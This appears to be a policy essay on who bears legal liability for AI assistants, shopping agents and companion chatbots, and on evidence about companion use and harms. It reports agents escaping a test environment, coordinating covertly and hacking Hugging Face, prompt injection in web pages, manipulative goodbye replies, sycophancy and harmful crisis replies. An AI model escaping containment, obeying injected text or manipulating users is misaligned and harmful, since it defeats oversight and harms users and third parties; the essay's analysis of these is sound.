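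In July 2024 a federal court in California let this theory proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants. The judge distinguished this from software that only applies criteria an employer has set. Maynard Nexsen, another law firm, explains that an employer's agent counts as an "employer" under the federal discrimination laws, so applicants can sue Workday directly.

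On May 16, 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which may cover millions of applicants. Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the firms representing the plaintiffs, announced in February that applicants aged 40 and over had until March 7, 2026, to join. No court appears to have decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday would have preferred to be treated as a mere supplier of tools, but the agent label ruled that out. However, this reasoning applies only under laws that cover agents, as discrimination laws do, so it would not help the student with a claim over her depression.

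### Ruling out the machine as defendant

California has barred one version of the argument that the tribunal identified in *Moffatt*. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reports that the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and that some developers had tried this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

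The law removes one defence but creates no new liability, so the student's parents would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. The company could still use other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It could not argue that the assistant had decided by itself to tell her to hide her illness, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen such advice. Because these arguments sound alike, a skilled lawyer will try to present the first as the second. But foreseeability depends on what the company knew or should have known, so the parents can respond with the company's own test results. If the assistant gave that advice in 300 of 1,000 test runs before release, the company could hardly call it unforeseeable.

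Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals or natural features such as rivers. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or serving as company officers.

These laws mostly confirm what courts already assume, but the idea of legal personhood for AI, which they reject, has had serious supporters. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Supporters can point out that corporations are legal persons too, and that a law could require an AI system to carry insurance. But if an AI person had too little insurance, its maker could avoid liability while a victim won the case and collected nothing. A personhood ban prevents this, but it does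 not decide which human or company should pay instead.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Who answers for an assistant's actions becomes a practical question when the assistant can spend money. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in 2026, are competing personal agents for consumers. Dots can make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

Suppose an adult tells an agent of this kind to buy four notebooks for up to $50, and it orders forty for $400. A court would probably treat the order as the user's, because the software is her tool. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes it as a tool. The user would therefore owe the shop $400, unless the shop knew or should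 have known that the order was a mistake.

This makes her worse off than the mother who sent her nephew. The nephew's lack of authority could protect the mother, and the shop could pursue him for its loss. With software, the spending limit is a private instruction to a tool, and there is no human agent to sue. A court could soften the result by borrowing agency law's idea of authority, but the shop would object that it could not see the limit.

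Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, identifies three ways purchases by an AI agent can go wrong: ambiguous instructions, errors that take the agent beyond its authorisation, and prompt injection, in which text on a web page manipulates the agent. General principles of contract law suggest that responsibility differs among the three.

| What went wrong | Must an adult user pay the seller? | Who else might bear the loss |
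|---|---|---|
| She asked for "a good hotel in New York" and got a very expensive one | Probably | Nobody, unless the provider had promised to ask her first |
| The agent ignored a clear spending limit | Probably, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake | The provider, if it broke a promise or was careless |
| The seller hid instructions to the agent in its web page | Probably not, because the seller acted dishonestly | The seller |

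Payment law may not help the user much. A US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but it defines unauthorised use as use by a "person" without authority. An AI agent is not a person, and the user gave it access to her account. A card company could refuse to treat the purchase as unauthorised, although it might still refund her to keep her as a customer. In the European Union she could usually return the notebooks within 14 days without giving a reason, as with most online purchases.

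The 16-year-old student is in a better position than an adult. American states generally let minors cancel their contracts, except those for necessities, so she could probably recover the $400 her assistant spent if she returned whatever she still had from the purchase. Her age protects her whether the law treats the assistant as a tool, an agent or a companion. If the shopping account belonged to her mother, the shop would argue that the mother had allowed her daughter to use it, and the dispute would be about an adult's liability.

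Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, would regulate this market without settling who pays. It would require large online platforms to admit AI agents that users have authorised, and the Federal Trade Commission would register the agents' providers. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's (2026) summary of the June draft, agents would have to act in the user's best interest and make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would also require agents to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records, and users could not waive these duties.

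The duties resemble those of a human agent, and in practice they would fall on the provider. But the law firm notes that the bill does not address when an agent can bind its user, or how to divide the losses from an unauthorised purchase. The bill could even weaken the user's position, because a shop that had received proof of valid authorisation could argue that it reasonably relied on that proof. The proof would need to include the spending limit.

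A sensible rule would make the user pay when the instruction was vague and the provider pay when its agent breaks a clear one, since the provider can reduce such errors and spread their cost over all its customers. Providers would object that some users would regret a purchase and then falsely claim to have set a limit. The auditable records in Warner's bill would largely resolve this problem by showing what the user had typed.

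### The Senate and rogue agents

Congress has been more concerned with agents that cause harm nobody asked for than with mistaken purchases, where a user at least gave an instruction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 carried out the attack.

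The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that this requirement is hard to apply to an agent that acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted. This gap is serious in criminal law but smaller in civil law, because negligence does not require intent. Paul Ohm, another law professor, told senators on September 30 that state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil claims (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

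The Trump administration also prefers existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful developers must be. Both the company that trained a model and the user who deploys it affect its behaviour, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

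On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the US hacking law. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators (whoever runs an agent) would face criminal and civil liability if they knowingly let it recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both kinds of liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

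Hawley described the plan as covering "reckless" design, but the reported test for developers is closer to ordinary carelessness. After the incidents of 2026, a leading developer would struggle to claim that it did not know its agents could hack, so most disputes would be about which safeguards were reasonable. The test for operators is more lenient. A user who asked an agent to find a cheap flight would probably not be liable if it broke into an airline's database, unless she knew of the danger and ignored it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents.

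Other proposals would not require proof of carelessness. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to an AI cyberattack, and a right for victims to sue under the hacking law. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not help the student, because her assistant has not hacked anyone.

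### Does the word shift blame from the maker?

Hawley told the hearing that when AI executives admit their product is out of control, their next words are "But we're not responsible for it". He insisted that agents are products and that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". The words "agent" and "companion" suggest somebody with a will of their own, and "rogue" suggests somebody who has disobeyed. People who think of software this way may blame it for a harm and overlook the company that trained it and chose to release it.

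Courts have given companies little benefit from such language. The tribunal in *Moffatt* took only a few sentences to dismiss the idea that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. In *Garcia*, the judge wrote that a chatbot is not a person and let claims proceed against the company, its founders and Google. The labels have sometimes increased a company's legal exposure. Mobley was able to sue a software supplier under employment law as an "agent", and a growing number of states require a crisis protocol and impose other duties for "companion" chatbots. These are mostly early rulings, and a jury may be more easily influenced by words than a judge, but there is little evidence that the vocabulary already protects AI companies in court.

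The argument is stronger when a company shifts the blame to the user. If a company tells a customer that the assistant is "your agent", it implies that she is the principal, who is responsible for what an agent does. AB 316 would not prevent this, because it bars blaming the machine but still lets a company argue that another person was at fault. The law also applies to people who used AI, so a user whose agent harmed somebody else could not blame the machine either. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

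A legal principal answers for an agent partly because she controls it, but a consumer controls very little of how an AI agent works. The user who asked for four notebooks could set a budget, but only the provider could make the system check it before placing the order. Users are still sometimes to blame, as when someone tells an agent to break into a rival's email.

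## Does the line between tool and companion match the risk?

Companion laws are based on the premise that apps offering a relationship endanger people in ways that general assistants do not. Some of these laws hardly depend on the premise because they cover nearly every chatbot. But exempting tools, or barring minors only from companions as the GUARD Act would, makes sense only if the premise is roughly true. Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of it by measuring what people use assistants for and by running experiments and audits.

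### How many people use assistants for company

Emotional conversations are a small part of how people use general assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated tools to classify a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. According to a United Nations University summary, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games or role-play. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is about 48 million a day.

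The figures for Claude are similar. In Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that the user wanted things like personal advice, counselling or company for emotional reasons. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026. The 2.9% and 6% figures can't be compared directly, because the newer category includes questions about careers and money and leaves out people who only want company.

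These figures are shares of messages or conversations, and the share of people can be very different. Suppose a woman sends ChatGPT fifty messages in a month, forty-nine about recipes and one about her divorce. Only 2% of her messages are personal, which is about the average. If everyone used ChatGPT as she does, all 700 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* would have confided in it. If a small group sent only personal messages and everyone else sent none, the same 2% could come from 14 million people or fewer.

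Surveys count people directly and give much higher figures. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,028 UK adults before an experiment. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so weekly, which would be more than four million adults nationwide. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found significant emotional or social use among 27% of American adults who use the internet.

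Most of this use seems to happen on general assistants. In the UK survey, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT for it, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship. A product's label still predicts a good deal about how a person uses it. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users mainly wanted company, and 13 of 15 ChatGPT users mainly wanted help with tasks. But about a third of the ChatGPT users had also come to use it for emotional support. Anthropic also found that coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship that the user hadn't originally sought.

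Young people use AI for company at least as much. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had one too. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

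Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds, and more than a third of the 9-year-olds, had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* that most children say they use chatbots both for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. The student who confides in her homework assistant is therefore not unusual.

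### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

A survey cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely, but a randomised trial can test the effect of whatever the researchers assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Personal topics were meant to resemble using a companion, and non-personal topics using a general assistant.

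The results give the companion laws little support. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier than choosing topics freely (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5). Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. People can apparently become dependent on a chatbot even if they use it only for non-personal topics.

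Users of the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, by 0.11 points, although that voice might seem the riskiest design. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, adds that people who were dependent early in the trial improved more with the engaging voice than with text. The benefits of voice faded with longer daily use.

All of these effects are small. More worryingly, the trial found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chosen to chat longer. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. But the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday might explain both changes.

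Discussing a personal topic with ChatGPT is also quite different from having a companion that claims to care. Kirk and colleagues therefore altered the internal workings of Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

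The relationship-seeking versions raised users' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100, and their sense of being understood by 10, compared with the versions that avoided a relationship. They were also more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. People thus became more attached to the chatbot as its appeal wore off. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological and social health.

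This is good causal evidence that a companion-like manner makes people attached, but it does not show that the attachment harmed them. The researchers also scored 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. General assistants are acquiring the manner that companion laws were written to address, which weakens the case for separating companions from assistants.

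*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant effect on their social health. But three weeks is short, and people who download Replika because they are lonely may react differently from volunteers told to use it.

Many users say that chatbots help them. Half of the Americans who use AI for personal, emotional or social questions told Elon's pollsters that it makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset, according to a Korean news report, 김 (2026), *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, 20% of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy told a personal story of its positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People who post such stories are not a random sample, and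 someone who feels better tonight could still become dependent over a year. Still, a law that removed these conversations would take away something many people value.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. The researchers had an AI model chat briefly with six popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. They looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so on average:

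- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.AI: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%

The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and it sold no premium extras at the time.

The researchers then tested whether these replies work. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 American adults said goodbye to a chatbot and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. Those who got the polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those told that the chatbot wanted "to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more. Those whose chatbot pleaded with them stayed for 42 seconds. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity explained part of the extra time when the chatbot had one more thing to say, while anger explained some of the extra messages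 but not the extra time. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra 82 seconds harms nobody by itself, but a chatbot that can keep a user talking after they say they want to leave may do so every night. The extra time matters more for a 16-year-old at one in the morning. The experiment measured a single goodbye, so it does not show whether these replies cause dependence.

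In the study, the companion app Flourish never used these tactics, while PolyBuzz used them in more than half of its replies. Most companion laws would probably give both apps the same duties. The researchers did not test general assistants, so the study cannot show that companion apps manipulate people more than ChatGPT does.

### Replies to users in crisis

The strongest support for the premise comes from an audit by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the research group FAR.AI. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested companion apps and general assistants under the same conditions. An AI model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and a second AI model counted harmful behaviours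 such as encouraging a plan, glorifying suicide or discouraging contact with other people.

Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, and general assistants 5.0. The results for individual systems are more revealing:

| System | Type | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
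| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General assistant | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10.0% |

Companion apps also referred users to a crisis service less often than general assistants did (5.4% compared with 82.9%). But Grok did worse than Replika on the measure in the table. A law that covered only apps sold for companionship would include Replika and miss Grok. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the safest system tested, showed at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations.

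The audit has important limits. The users were simulated, and their speech and circumstances reflected life in Singapore. Experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the only judge of the conversations was an OpenAI model. It might have been biased towards GPT-5.5, though this would not explain why Claude did better. The results describe the versions available in mid-2026, and companies update these systems often.

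The total risk also depends on how many people use each kind of system. Suppose that for every 5 people who seek support from a companion app, 68 seek it from a general assistant, as in the UK survey. If each person had the same number of crisis conversations, general assistants would produce about four-fifths of the harmful behaviours, despite their lower rate. But Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion apps. If companion app users also had four times as many crisis conversations, each kind of system would produce about half of the harmful behaviours. If all the assistant users also used GPT-5.5, which averaged 2.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, companion apps would produce about two-thirds of the total.

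These calculations are crude, but both groups account for a substantial share of the harm in all of them. The premise is therefore partly right. A typical companion app handles a crisis worse than a typical assistant, and some companion apps use tactics that the law could reasonably forbid. But a law that leaves out general assistants would miss many of the people at risk, and at least one system that performed as badly as the companion apps.

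### Four other ways to assign duties

Legislators could avoid classifying whole systems by attaching duties to particular features, to what happens in a conversation or to the user's age, or by imposing the same duty on every chatbot. Several newer laws already combine these approaches.

| Duties depend on | Coverage | Ease of evasion | Privacy cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Any system with a listed feature | Moderate: a company can find an unlisted substitute | Low | Good for memory and notifications, harder for manner |
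| The conversation | Anyone whose conversation becomes risky | Hard by relabelling, easy with a weak detector | Potentially high | Fair, through test conversations |
| The user's age | Minors only | Easy for many children | High if adults must prove their age | Easy to see whether a check exists, hard to see how well it works |
| Nothing: one duty for every chatbot | Nearly everyone | Hard | Low for disclosure, higher for crisis detection | Good, because one test fits all |

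A rule based on features would cover the student's assistant from the first day if the assistant had a listed feature, whether the company called it a tutor or a friend. It would also rightly treat Flourish and PolyBuzz differently. But legislators could choose the wrong features. The evidence is strongest for manipulative goodbyes and a relationship-seeking manner. It is weaker for memory, which several laws restrict. When Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations, users did not find them any more engaging, likeable or helpful, though memory may matter more after a year than after the four weeks they studied. The trials did not test unprompted messages.

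Companies can evade a narrow list of banned tactics. If a law banned only making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, an app could make them curious instead, which worked better in the experiment. A broader rule would require a chatbot to accept a goodbye and stop. An official could test this with a few hundred fake goodbyes, without reading anyone's messages.

A chatbot's manner is harder to regulate because it varies by degree. In the UK trial, attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, and the most intense versions put people off. A ban on only extreme displays of affection would therefore leave the designs that create the most attachment on the market. A stricter ban might make a homework assistant cold to a student who has just failed an exam.

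A duty that begins when a conversation becomes risky fits the student's case best, because her use changed while the product stayed the same. The company could not avoid the duty by advertising its product as a study aid. The duty would also encourage companies to find out which conversations are risky. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of its guidance conversations but 25% of those about relationships. It trained newer models to reduce this, and the rate in relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 was half that of the previous version, though Anthropic could not prove that the training caused the drop.

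The main drawback is that the system has to monitor private conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI used automated tools for their usage studies, so monitoring doesn't require employees to read the messages. But aggregate statistics are much less intrusive than an alert about one person. If a detector of personal conversations wrongly flagged 1% of ChatGPT's other messages, it would raise about 25 million false alarms a day, based on 2.5 billion daily messages. Most people would ignore a false alarm that only showed them a crisis number, but the system would be intolerable if each one led to a call to a parent or the police.

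A company could also comply with a duty to detect crises while its chatbot remained dangerous. Grok detected the crisis in 85% of the audit's conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. The legal test should therefore be how the chatbot responds. Regulators can check this with simulated users, as the Singapore audit did without the companies' cooperation, although they would want human experts to review at least some of the results.

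Protecting minors has the most political support, with good reason, since children are less able to judge a chatbot's claims or leave a conversation. But the experiments provide little evidence of how much more vulnerable children are. The average participant was about 40 in the MIT and OpenAI trial and 42 in the goodbye experiment, and the UK trial recruited only adults. So the strictest rules protect the group that researchers have studied least. This may be sensible caution, but legislators should not present results from adults as proof about children.

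An age rule would protect the student for less than two years and would not protect a lonely 45-year-old at all. Children can also evade it easily. The Common Sense Media survey shows that a stated minimum age achieves little, and a child can get past a stricter check by borrowing a parent's account. Checks that work better usually require adults to provide something too, such as a face scan or an identity document, unless they rely on an age signal from the phone. An official can easily see whether a chatbot asks for a user's age, but would need a separate study to find out how many children get through.

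If every chatbot that can discuss open-ended topics had to respond safely to a suicidal user, most of the arguments about definitions would disappear. It would not matter whether Grok was a companion or whether the student's assistant was primarily a tutor, and officials could run the same test on both. The company would have to detect a crisis, which would reduce privacy somewhat, but it would not need to know anyone's age or keep a profile of the user.

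The objection to a universal duty is that it must be light enough for small companies and simple tools. A law can reasonably require an airline's chatbot to give a crisis number, but it makes no sense to require the airline to study whether passengers are becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A duty that suits every chatbot will therefore do little about attachment that grows over months.

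A crisis duty for every open-ended chatbot would work better alongside rules against specific manipulative features. Neither rule would require the company to decide whether its product is a companion, and officials could test compliance with both from outside. Age could determine a few additional protections, so a user whose age was misjudged would still have the basic ones. The student would get a safe reply if she mentioned suicide, and the assistant would have to let her go when she said goodnight. Neither rule would stop it from agreeing with her, night after night, that her parents do not understand her. To address that, the company would have to study long conversations, and researchers would have to run trials much longer than four weeks.
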